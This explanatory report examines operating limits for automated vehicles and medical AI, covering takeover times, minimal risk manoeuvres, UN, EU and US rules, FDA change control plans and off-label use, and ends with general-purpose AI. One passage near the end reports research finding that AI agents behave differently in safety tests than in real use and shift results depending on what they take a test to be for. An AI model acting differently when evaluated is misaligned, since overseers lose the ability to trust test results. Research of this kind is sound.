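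At 60 km/h, the maximum speed in the 2021 version, the full handover distance is about 200 metres. That version required the sensors to detect a road user at least 46 metres ahead, which is enough to brake from that speed but far too short for the whole handover. The system has to get earlier warning from maps or reports from other sources.

Unplanned events can be harder. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects that the lane markings disappear 200 metres ahead. At that speed it will reach that point in five and a half seconds, well before the ten seconds are over, and the driver may not have taken over yet. The system must be able to drive a short way without markings, or slow down sharply. Tests should therefore extend some way beyond the stated boundary, because a manufacturer that tests only up to it has no evidence for some of the driving the system will do during a handover.

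Drivers who are less ready would need longer notice. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment on drivers woken from sleep, in which the car raised the driver's reclined seat and gave 30 seconds to take over before stopping. At 130 km/h, a car that waited 30 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would travel almost 1,250 metres.

The lane-keeping rules may soon cover fewer new cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exclude cars whose lane-keeping systems are approved under the UN's newer regulation on automated driving.

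### How well drivers take over

Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to start driving, but many are slower than the average suggests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature. The mean takeover time in that analysis was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, the times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest.

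Traffic and distractions affect how long drivers take to take over. In one of the experiments in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, among drivers who had been reading, young drivers took 3.61 seconds and older drivers took 4.33, although the first experiment found no clear effect of age.

These figures measure when drivers begin to steer or brake deliberately, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers may do either before they understand the traffic well enough to drive safely. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) points out that a driver can respond quickly and still coordinate the manoeuvre poorly.

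Drivers therefore need more time than it takes them to touch the controls. The studies in the review recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended period exceeds the average takeover time by about six seconds, which is more than twice as long as the takeover itself. They also find that too much notice can make takeovers worse. A driver who sees no problem ahead may treat an early demand as a false alarm.

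The UN's ten seconds falls in the middle of the recommended range. Slow drivers have some extra time because they can still take over during the minimal risk manoeuvre. From 130 km/h this lasts about nine seconds, so the car stops about 19 seconds after the demand. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment without any emergency in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, so even 19 seconds would be too short for some people.

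Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was smaller in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

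In the recordings, the danger often peaks after the handover, so a company that stops counting incidents when its system disengages will miss some of the most dangerous moments. This timing does not show that the drivers made the situation more dangerous. They took over while a gap was closing, and it would have kept closing for a moment whoever was in control. The recordings also cannot show what the system would have done if it had stayed on.

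Level 3 drivers could do better or worse than these Level 2 drivers. They could do worse because they may be reading when the takeover request comes, whereas Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the Level 2 driver had begun to act before the system switched off. Level 3 drivers could do better because they normally get ten seconds' notice, while many of these Level 2 drivers got no takeover request at all.

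A takeover request helps little if the system detects its limits late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations beyond what their steering could handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have begun to steer more than two seconds after the car left its lane.

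### Help from a person elsewhere

When nobody on board can drive, a vehicle may be able to request help over a data connection. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or suggests a route, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes from a distance.

Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that a remote assistant can help only once the vehicle is stationary. A driverless lorry that comes to confusing roadworks must stop, perhaps where it blocks traffic, and wait for advice. A remote driver could take over before the lorry reached the roadworks and steer it through without stopping. Remote driving therefore has an advantage where stopping is dangerous, but it needs a faster and more reliable connection. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the paper analyses likely situations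 rather than testing the two methods. Zoox and Waymo have both chosen remote assistance.

Neither remote assistance nor remote driving is a complete fallback, because the connection can fail. A remotely assisted vehicle is still driving itself when this happens. If a remote driver loses the connection at 50 km/h, the vehicle travels almost 14 metres every second with nobody steering it, unless something on board takes over.

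### When stopping is dangerous

A common objection to all these rules is that they treat a stationary vehicle as safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and one that stops in a city can block an ambulance. The Waymo taxi that stopped short of the flood on San Francisco's Oak Street avoided the water but held up other drivers.

Under the official definition, a "minimal risk condition" reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues) argues that a vehicle that brakes in a straight line without assessing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that this kind of braking could be unsafe on a city street with another vehicle following.

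A rough calculation shows how hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. If two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car must brake at about 4.5 m/s² to avoid hitting a lead car that brakes at 4 m/s². That is firm but manageable. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the second must brake at more than 10 m/s², which most cars cannot do even on a dry road. This helps to explain why both the UN and EU rules aim to limit braking to 4 m/s².

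Gentle braking protects the car behind during the stop, but a car left in a fast lane is still a danger to drivers who arrive later. The UN rules therefore allow a lane-keeping system to operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. This helps only where there is a hard shoulder and a gap in the traffic.

The risk of stopping justifies choosing the place carefully and beginning early, but it is a weak reason to keep driving after a clear exit from the ODD. That risk is at least fairly familiar, whereas there may be no evidence about how the system drives in the new conditions. The decision is harder when the monitor may be wrong about whether the vehicle has left the ODD.

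### A simple stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the vehicle is outside its ODD, C the harm to expect from continuing if it is, and S the harm to expect from stopping. If continuing inside the ODD does no harm, the vehicle should stop when:

p × C > S

Only about 9% of alarms from the monitor for rare ODD exits were true, so p is 0.09 after an alarm. Suppose continuing outside the ODD has an expected harm of 100 units. The expected harm of continuing after the alarm is then 0.09 × 100 = 9 units.

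| Stopping place | Harm of continuing | Harm of stopping | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet kerb | 9 | 2 | Stop |
| Live motorway lane | 9 | 20 | Continue for now |

An alarm from the same monitor can justify stopping in one place and continuing in another. The two choices do equal expected harm when the probability that the alarm is real equals S, the expected harm from stopping, divided by C, the expected harm from continuing if the alarm is real. This threshold is 2% at the kerb and 20% on the motorway. At the kerb, the vehicle should stop even though the alarm is probably false. On the motorway, stopping would do more than twice as much expected harm as continuing.

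Under this rule, the car should continue only while an ODD exit remains unlikely. If a second, independent monitor also detects one and p rises to 90%, the expected harm of continuing is 90 units, and the car should stop even in the motorway lane.

A vehicle usually has more than two options. Suppose the car on the motorway could slow down and drive another kilometre to a lay-by, where stopping has a harm of 2. If driving there slowly outside the ODD has an expected harm of 30, the total is:

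0.09 × 30 + 2 = 4.7 units

This is better than continuing normally (9 units) or stopping in the lane (20 units). Slowing down also gives the monitor more time to confirm or withdraw the alarm.

Choosing the numbers is the difficult part. A company might estimate the harm of stopping from crash records for broken-down cars, but it will have little data on what happens when its system drives outside its ODD. If C were 300 instead of 100, the expected harm of continuing would be 27 units, and stopping in the motorway lane would be better. A company under pressure to avoid traffic jams could choose a low value for C and make almost any decision to continue look reasonable. The values, like the limits, need evidence and outside scrutiny.

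EU law requires a driverless vehicle to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches its ODD boundary, without weighing the harms of doing so. Weighing them is still useful for deciding how much evidence should be needed to conclude that the vehicle has left its ODD, and for comparing the places where it could stop.

### Able to drive but not to stop safely

The stopping rule also assumes that the vehicle can stop as safely outside its ODD as inside. Brettin and colleagues describe a case where this may be false. An automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and a remote driver takes over to steer it through. Halfway along, the connection fails. The car has to stop by itself among cones and workers, although its automated system was never designed for roadworks.

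Nothing would have seemed wrong until the connection failed, because the car was moving normally and a competent person was driving. The car could still drive outside its ODD, but nobody had shown that it could still stop safely there. In that case, S in the stopping rule is unknown and could be as high as the harm of continuing.

Their solution is to give remote driving its own ODD, containing only conditions in which the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. This ODD could include roadworks if the vehicle had a separate system that could bring it to a safe stop there. Stopping would be easier than driving all the way through, but the system would still need to recognise workers and find a clear place to stop, in the kind of situation that the main system could not handle.

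Brettin and colleagues present this as a concept, with an example but no road tests. One of them works for Vay, although the proposal would restrict where companies like Vay could operate. They accept that an operator might have good reason to go beyond the limit, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

The principle applies to automated driving too. A manufacturer should include a condition in an ODD only if the vehicle can both drive and stop safely in it. If the airport shuttle can follow its route on a thin layer of ice at 15 km/h but would slide into a junction when it tried to stop, its ODD should exclude ice.

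An undetected exit is dangerous for the same reason. The shuttle may cross the ice many times without trouble. Harm occurs only when it also has to stop, for instance because a sensor fails or a person steps out. The manufacturer could mistake the record of successful trips for evidence that the shuttle is safe on ice, although it has lost the ability to stop safely there and none of those trips tested that ability.

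Conditions that fluctuate around a limit cause a different problem. Brettin and colleagues give two examples of ODD limits: a connection delay of no more than 250 milliseconds and humidity below 90%. If the delay varies between 240 and 260 milliseconds, the vehicle could repeatedly hand control to another system and take it back, or begin stopping and then change course. Brettin and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

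Using separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the ODD would reduce rapid switching, some of which the law already prevents. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver of a lane-keeping car cannot reactivate the system without restarting the car, and a driverless vehicle in the EU must stay where it is until a check confirms that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. But a driver who responds to a transition demand in time may be able to switch the system on again a minute later, and then get another demand when the rain picks up. A minimum waiting time would prevent this, but it would also rule out some driving that the system could have done safely.

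### Pausing a whole fleet

An operator can avoid many dangerous stops by withdrawing vehicles before they reach the problem, as Waymo did before the storms of Thanksgiving week. A taxi that stays parked and doesn't accept a passenger causes little harm, but it could cause a good deal by stopping in a flooded street an hour later. A pause works best when it applies to all vehicles at once and prevents them from activating.

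Pauses also suit faults in shared software, because the operator does not have to wait for each car to make the same mistake. The operator can limit the pause to the conditions involved, such as motorways, so that the cars keep working elsewhere.

Vehicles that are already carrying passengers are harder to deal with. If an operator orders a thousand of them to stop immediately, they could block roads, including motorways. It is usually better to stop accepting new trips, let the vehicles finish or shorten their current ones, and send them to places where they can park. This takes time, so the operator has to decide before conditions become dangerous.

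A long pause makes passengers less safe if they travel with worse drivers instead. An operator whose cars are safer than human drivers in dry weather should therefore be reluctant to withdraw them from a whole region because of a storm in one part of it.

### Refusing a result in medicine

A medical program that analyses one patient at a time can usually stop without creating an immediate danger. If IDx-DR, an eye-screening device, keeps rejecting a patient's photographs, the staff refer the patient to a specialist. Referral is a safe fallback, provided that the patient can get an appointment.

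The referral matters because many patients with unusable photographs have the disease. Among these patients in the device's main trial, 30% of those whose eyes experts could grade had the disease, compared with 24% of the people who got a result. The group was small, so the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that a clinic can safely ignore these patients.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and the device rejects the photographs of 40. If 30% of those 40 have the disease, 12 people need treatment or closer monitoring. If half of the 40 never see a specialist, the clinic will miss about six of the 12, even though the device worked as intended. Those patients will not appear among the device's errors, because it never gave them a result. A clinic should therefore count both how many photographs the device rejects and how many referred patients are actually examined.

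Where specialists are scarce, sending the rejected photographs to a human reader might be cheaper than referring the patient. The trial doesn't show how well this would work, because its experts graded higher-quality photographs that a professional had taken with a different camera.

Hospitals can also withdraw a program from all patients, as the University of Michigan's hospital did when its sepsis program produced too many false alerts. This was fairly easy because the program only advised doctors and nurses, who could keep assessing patients without it. A clinic that relies on an autonomous device because it has no eye specialist would need another way to screen patients before it could safely switch the device off.

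## Who sets, widens and answers for the limits

Manufacturers usually set the limits on their own systems, and a regulator then assesses whether the evidence supports using the system within them. This is practical because the manufacturer knows what it designed and tested, but it gives the manufacturer a lot of control over what the regulator examines.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the European Commission's research centre, describes how the EU approves driverless vehicles. The manufacturer declares the ODD, justifies it to the approval authority and supplies evidence that the vehicle is safe throughout it. The authority leaves out any standard test scenario that lies outside the ODD. A manufacturer that excludes motorways therefore does not have to show that its vehicle can join one, although the vehicle must still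 recognise the ODD's boundary and stop safely.

The authority mainly checks the manufacturer's evidence. It spot-checks the safety argument, agrees on test settings that cover the ODD well enough, and chooses some tests to conduct or watch. It must include some physical tests but decides how many. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules of every EU country in its ODD, though the authority does not have to test in each one.

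Spot checks are better at finding widespread mistakes than isolated ones. Suppose a manufacturer submits 1,000 test results, of which 20 are wrong, and the authority repeats 30 tests chosen at random. The authority has about a 54% chance of missing all 20 errors. It can improve its chances of finding one by choosing the tests where it most expects errors.

An EU rule requires the manufacturer to show that its vehicles do not increase risk compared with manually driven ones, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Checking each scenario can reveal a dangerous condition that a good average would hide, but it protects people only in the scenarios that someone has identified.

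### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving, which cover Levels 3 to 5. Their technical requirements are closely matched, but they belong to different treaties. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain the difference:

- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. It is binding, and countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals.
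- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the US, Canada and China. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

Both require a description of the ODD. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the January draft of the global regulation, says this description must cover geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. The manufacturer must then present a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk within that ODD. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

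Once vehicles are in service, the rules also require manufacturers to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Operation outside the ODD is one of the reportable events, according to Sandhu and colleagues. A manufacturer therefore cannot omit such driving on the grounds that the system was not designed for those conditions, although it can report only the cases it knows about.

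Neither instrument sets a numerical pass mark for safety. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records a co-chair's explanation that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. This approach works for systems with very different ODDs, since one test could hardly suit both an airport shuttle and a motorway lorry. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

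The accompanying guidance document is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It will explain the rules without adding obligations. A second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029, includes the ODD description. GlobalAutoRegs, which catalogues the forum's documents, lists a September paper in which the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

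The rules take effect on different dates in different countries. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that they should enter into force in about a month. That is too early for Regulation No. 185, because its treaty gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. The UN's lane-keeping regulation was adopted in June 2020 and took effect the following January, so early 2027 is a reasonable expectation for No. 185. Sandhu and colleagues expect broader implementation in 2027. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records a meeting at which China's delegate said the country was already preparing a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

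### The position in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves an ODD before a car goes on sale. Some states control where driverless cars may operate. California's DMV, for example, approved Waymo's ODD and later barred the company's cars from freeways. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* points out that Congress has yet to settle how much states may regulate driverless cars.

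The US voted for the global regulation but is unlikely to adopt it. Under the treaty, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the text, and to explain in writing if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, but a safety case requires considerable judgment. Sidley's lawyers think the US will "almost certainly" not adopt the UN text.

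NHTSA began work on its own performance requirements in March 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to develop a national standard. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA has withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme under which the agency would have reviewed and overseen automated vehicles.

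On 31 July 2026, NHTSA also opened a docket, a public file for comments, on new guidance for automated driving. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and later combine them. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency's first of this kind since 2017. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and driverless deployment. No chapter is titled after the ODD, but several would be hard to write without discussing it.

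For now, federal oversight depends heavily on what happens after cars are on the road. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems between June and December 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency's follow-up contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The crash counts do not show which kind of system is safer, because they do not account for how far each kind drove. They also cannot show in advance whether a proposed ODD is safe.

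### Taking a vehicle to a new area

A company that wants to widen an ODD usually has evidence from the old one, but some of it may no longer count. Under the EU guidance, a manufacturer that adds a location must have the approval amended, and the authority may require further tests. Once the authority has approved a location, those tests should not need to be repeated there. A city can still ask a bus operator to show that the whole service is safe, including arrangements outside the vehicle, but it should not duplicate the EU assessment.

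NHTSA has a more gradual procedure for vehicles that need an exemption from federal safety standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. It grants the exemption along with an "operational authorization" that matches what the system can do at the time. Later authorizations can permit more as the system improves. A company might begin at low speed in a small area and use that experience to apply for broader permission.

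With the gradual approach, NHTSA does not have to guess what a vehicle will be able to do years later. The approach also makes each expansion quicker and perhaps less open to scrutiny. NHTSA must invite public comment on an exemption, but its notice describes no such step for later authorisations. Vehicles that already meet the federal standards do not need this permission.

The UN's draft guidance on safety cases helps somewhat in deciding what is new about a new area. One passage referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), by WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed a more precise version covering behaviours, traffic density and types of dynamic element, such as vehicles and pedestrians.

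Suppose the airport shuttle moves to a second airport with similar roads and weather. Its old braking tests are still useful if the vehicle and road surfaces have not changed. Then the company can compare the two airports:

- **Behaviour:** if drivers at the second airport often ignore give-way lines, the company needs evidence that the shuttle can cope.
- **Traffic density:** if there are three times as many vehicles, the shuttle will have less room and will face difficult encounters more often.
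- **Types of road user:** if tractors there pull long trains of baggage trolleys, the shuttle must recognise that the last trolley belongs to the tractor at the front.

The company should also compare combinations of conditions. In a separate proposed amendment, WMG pointed out that the values of ODD attributes depend on each other, as do the attributes themselves. For example, both airports might have steep roads and rain, but only the second might have heavy rain on its steepest road.

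Some evidence has to be local even if two places seem identical. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) argues that a definition of the target operational domain should name the actual route or area, because parts of the safety case depend on it. A review of hazards along one airport's roads does not cover a blind corner at another airport. Risks can also differ between countries. Transport Canada's consultation on the global regulation, *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems*, asked whether Canadian driving conditions involve risks that the text does not cover.

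### Changing a medical device under an agreed plan

A medical-device manufacturer that wants to change its software may need a new FDA authorisation, which takes time and money. This can discourage developers from retraining AI software on new data, even though retraining can often make it more accurate. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies future changes and how it will test them. FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

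The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer describes each planned change, such as allowing an eye-screening program to use a second model of camera.
2. It writes a protocol for making the change. The protocol covers the data it will collect, how it will retrain the program, the tests and pass marks, and how it will deliver the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.
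4. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the manufacturer later makes a change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

The pass marks are the main protection. If a plan for adding a handheld camera had required the lower confidence limits of both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 80%, the handheld version of IDx-DR would have failed, because its lower limits were 76.9% and 78.4%. A manufacturer that could choose the pass mark after seeing these results might have been tempted to set it at 75%.

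FDA expects planned changes to keep the device within its intended use, although it accepts some limited extensions of the patients or equipment covered. For an eye-screening program, the boundary might look like this:

| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining on more photographs from the same camera to reduce missed cases | Yes |
| Adding a camera that produces the same type of photograph | Yes, with suitable tests |
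| Adding a group of patients for whom data were previously scarce | Possibly |
| Detecting glaucoma as well as diabetic retinopathy | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Making an improvement that the plan does not describe | No, and it may need a new submission |

FDA's guidance illustrates the limit with software that monitors patients in intensive care. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms if the plan includes this change. But if the retrained software turns out to be able to predict that a patient will become unstable, the manufacturer cannot advertise the new ability under the same plan.

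Companies bring many new devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The law also requires them to compare the new device with the version FDA authorised, not with one that a manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise each new device could be slightly further than the last from anything FDA had examined.

These plans change who judges the evidence. FDA approves the test in advance, but the manufacturer runs it and decides whether the update has passed. This is reasonable for a narrow change with a clear pass mark, but it would be a weak safeguard for a vague plan to "improve performance", because almost any result could count as success.

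### Who has to obey the limits

A Level 4 vehicle is supposed to enforce its own ODD, so a passenger does not decide whether the vehicle drives outside it. An intended-use statement, by contrast, restricts what a manufacturer may claim about a device, but in the US it does not generally stop a doctor from using the device for something else.

Such off-label use is common, and it is legal if it rests on "firm scientific rationale and on sound medical evidence", according to *Energy-Based Medical Devices in Plastic Surgery*. Advertising an unapproved use is illegal for doctors as well as manufacturers. A doctor could therefore use an eye-screening device labelled for patients aged 22 and over on a 16-year-old, but could not advertise the clinic's AI eye tests for teenagers.

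The doctor would bear more responsibility if the device missed the disease in an off-label patient. Off-label use is not negligent in itself, and a court would normally ask whether a competent doctor might have done the same. But the doctor could not rely on the manufacturer's trial, and the manufacturer could point out that it had excluded such patients. A manufacturer that accepts contractual liability for its device's results, as Digital Diagnostics does, would have good reason to exclude off-label patients from the contract.

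European rules also place much of the risk on the user. *Off-label drugs in laryngology*, a consensus statement by a medical society, warns that doctors who prescribe an unapproved drug take full responsibility for any harm, even if the patient consented. The rules for devices differ. Under EU device law, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on sale takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The EU AI Act will require hospitals to take measures to follow the instructions for high-risk AI, though this duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

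Doctors can also go off-label without knowing it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues warn that this is more likely when intended-use statements are vague and incomplete, for example when they omit the patient population.

There is little evidence on what health professionals think about off-label use of AI. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives (2025) surveyed 42 people in 2024, including 19 patients and 13 health professionals, about a rule that professionals should use AI only for the purpose it was designed for. Twenty-eight called the rule essential, eight important and one unimportant.

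The written comments were more divided. Some people thought the rule could prevent useful innovation, and one compared off-label AI to prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss. Another suggested requiring ethical approval before off-label use. Others thought only the designed use was likely to have been tested for safety. The survey was a small pilot, and the published totals do not separate health professionals from patients, so it cannot show what most clinicians would accept.

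### Protecting the public or shifting the blame

The case for narrow limits rests on validation. If a manufacturer has tested a device only on adults and with one camera, a narrow intended-use statement gives buyers an accurate account of the evidence. It also prevents the company from profiting from other uses until it has tested them. When someone ignores the limit, investigators have a definite standard to apply, as they did after the Autopilot crashes on roads with cross traffic.

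Critics reply that a sentence in a manual costs the manufacturer almost nothing and may mainly give it a defence in court. Tesla's argument that the driver decides where to use Autopilot and the disclaimers that contradict a radiology program's claims both leave the user responsible for the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

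Some respondents to Smith and Ives's survey had the same worry. Thirty-six of the 42 thought it essential or important for professionals to know that they are responsible for their use of AI. But one objected that holding professionals responsible is fair only if they can refuse to use the program or choose a better alternative. Another thought responsibility should lie with the hospital, since it often makes the decision to buy.

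The fairness of a limit depends largely on whether the person who takes the blame for a breach could have kept to it. In the eye-screening device, software could check the camera model, so a manufacturer that leaves this to a busy nurse is shifting work it could easily have done itself. It is reasonable to rely on staff to ask whether a patient is pregnant, because software cannot tell from a photograph, but the manufacturer can still make the program display the question before every test.

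The same reasoning applies to cars. A manufacturer can lock a driving system to mapped highways, and one that chooses not to should share the blame for foreseeable misuse. The Florida jury reached a similar result when it put a third of the responsibility on Tesla. Newer rules partly reflect this reasoning. The EU requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to analyse reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the UN instruments require them to address it and to report operation outside the ODD.

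Narrow limits are therefore most convincing as a safety measure when the manufacturer enforces the conditions it can check and counts how often people break the others. If 2% of a device's tests are on patients outside the stated limits, a clinic that runs 5,000 tests a year would run about 100 of them on such patients. A manufacturer that learns this and only repeats the warning is protecting itself more than the patients.

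### People the data left out

A limit that accurately reflects the evidence can still be unfair to the people it excludes. LumineticsCore is for people aged 22 and over because its trial enrolled nobody younger. The FDA classes device patients as paediatric until they turn 22, which explains the cutoff. Children with diabetes can also develop retinopathy, and many miss their eye examinations.

Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested the device in this group in the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. This suggests that children excluded from the AI test by the age limit may well go without any eye test.

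But the trial measured how many young people had an examination, not how accurate the device was. An earlier study by Wolf and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy in 310 young people. The device detected six of the seven cases of retinopathy, a sensitivity of 85.7%, which is close to the adult figure. With only seven cases, though, the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% to almost 100%, so the device might work as well in young people as in adults, or it might miss more than half of the cases.

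Better evidence would be expensive because the disease is much rarer in children. To estimate a sensitivity of about 87% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 174 people with the disease. The main adult trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients, and 24% of participants had the disease, so a similar trial would need about 720 adults. At the rate in the children's study, researchers would need about 7,700 children. A company with a large adult market has little commercial reason to pay for this.

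Supporters of strict limits can fairly answer that including children without evidence would not treat them equally, because they would get a device tested only on adults. Parents might also take a false negative as a reason to skip the specialist. The problem also affects groups that no label mentions. A dermatologist in Smith and Ives's survey wrote that much of the AI in the field is "not fit for skin of colour". If that is true of a particular program, an intended-use statement that omits skin colour nominally includes these patients but conceals that the program may fail them.

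The stronger complaint is about limits that nobody plans to remove. Someone chose whom to recruit for the trial, and the lack of data on the people left out then became a reason to exclude them from the product. Selling the product to adults produces more data on adults, so the gap can widen. Driverless taxis raise a similar issue if a company maps only profitable districts and then cites a lack of evidence when residents elsewhere ask for the service.

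Regulators have options between full authority and exclusion. A clinic could use the eye-screening program on children while a specialist reads every photograph, which would help collect the missing data. The manufacturer could include the younger group in a change control plan, with a pass mark agreed in advance, if FDA accepted that as a limited extension. FDA could make a study in children a condition of selling to adults. Each option requires money or specialists' time, and specialists are often scarce where children are missing their examinations.

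## Whether general-purpose AI can be given an envelope

Unlike an airport shuttle or an eye-screening device, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no single job. People use the same model to translate a letter, check a contract or ask about a rash, and its developer cannot know in advance which task a person will give it. An agent built on such a model can also browse websites, run programs and send messages.

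An envelope requires a list of operating conditions, evidence gathered under those conditions, and a way to detect when they no longer hold, all of which are difficult to provide for general-purpose systems.

Engineers can describe driving conditions using measurable attributes such as rain and road width, but there is no comparable list for text. A developer could limit a model to certain languages or subjects, yet the model might still answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the user rephrases it. There are also far more possible inputs. Ten road attributes with three bands each gave 59,049 combinations, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 words. The model accepts all of these messages, although most are gibberish.

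Evidence is hard to gather for the same reason. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Even a large set of inputs covers very little of what users will type.

Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

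The scores partly reflected what each model took the test to be about. In these tests, the models' wrong guesses made them look less safe than they were, which is mildly reassuring, but a different wrong guess could make a model look safer than it is. Road tests do not have this problem, because a tyre grips wet asphalt the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it.

Out-of-distribution detectors also do little to detect use outside the envelope, because developers train general models on so much text that few questions look unfamiliar. A model can get a child's dose of a common medicine wrong even though the question resembles thousands of others.

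### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the medical-device concept of intended purpose to AI in general. The provider again defines the purpose, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose largely determines whether the system is "high-risk", a category that includes software for sorting job applications and scoring borrowers.

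A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a person checks its results, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. The classification therefore depends on the system's purpose, not on how much authority it has. A program that advises a bank officer to refuse a loan can be high-risk, just like one that sends the refusal itself.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality", as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) explains. A system is a product that someone builds with a model as a component. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that different companies may provide the model and the system, each with its own duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems by their risks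 and models by their capabilities. The Act therefore does not have to identify a single purpose for a general-purpose model.

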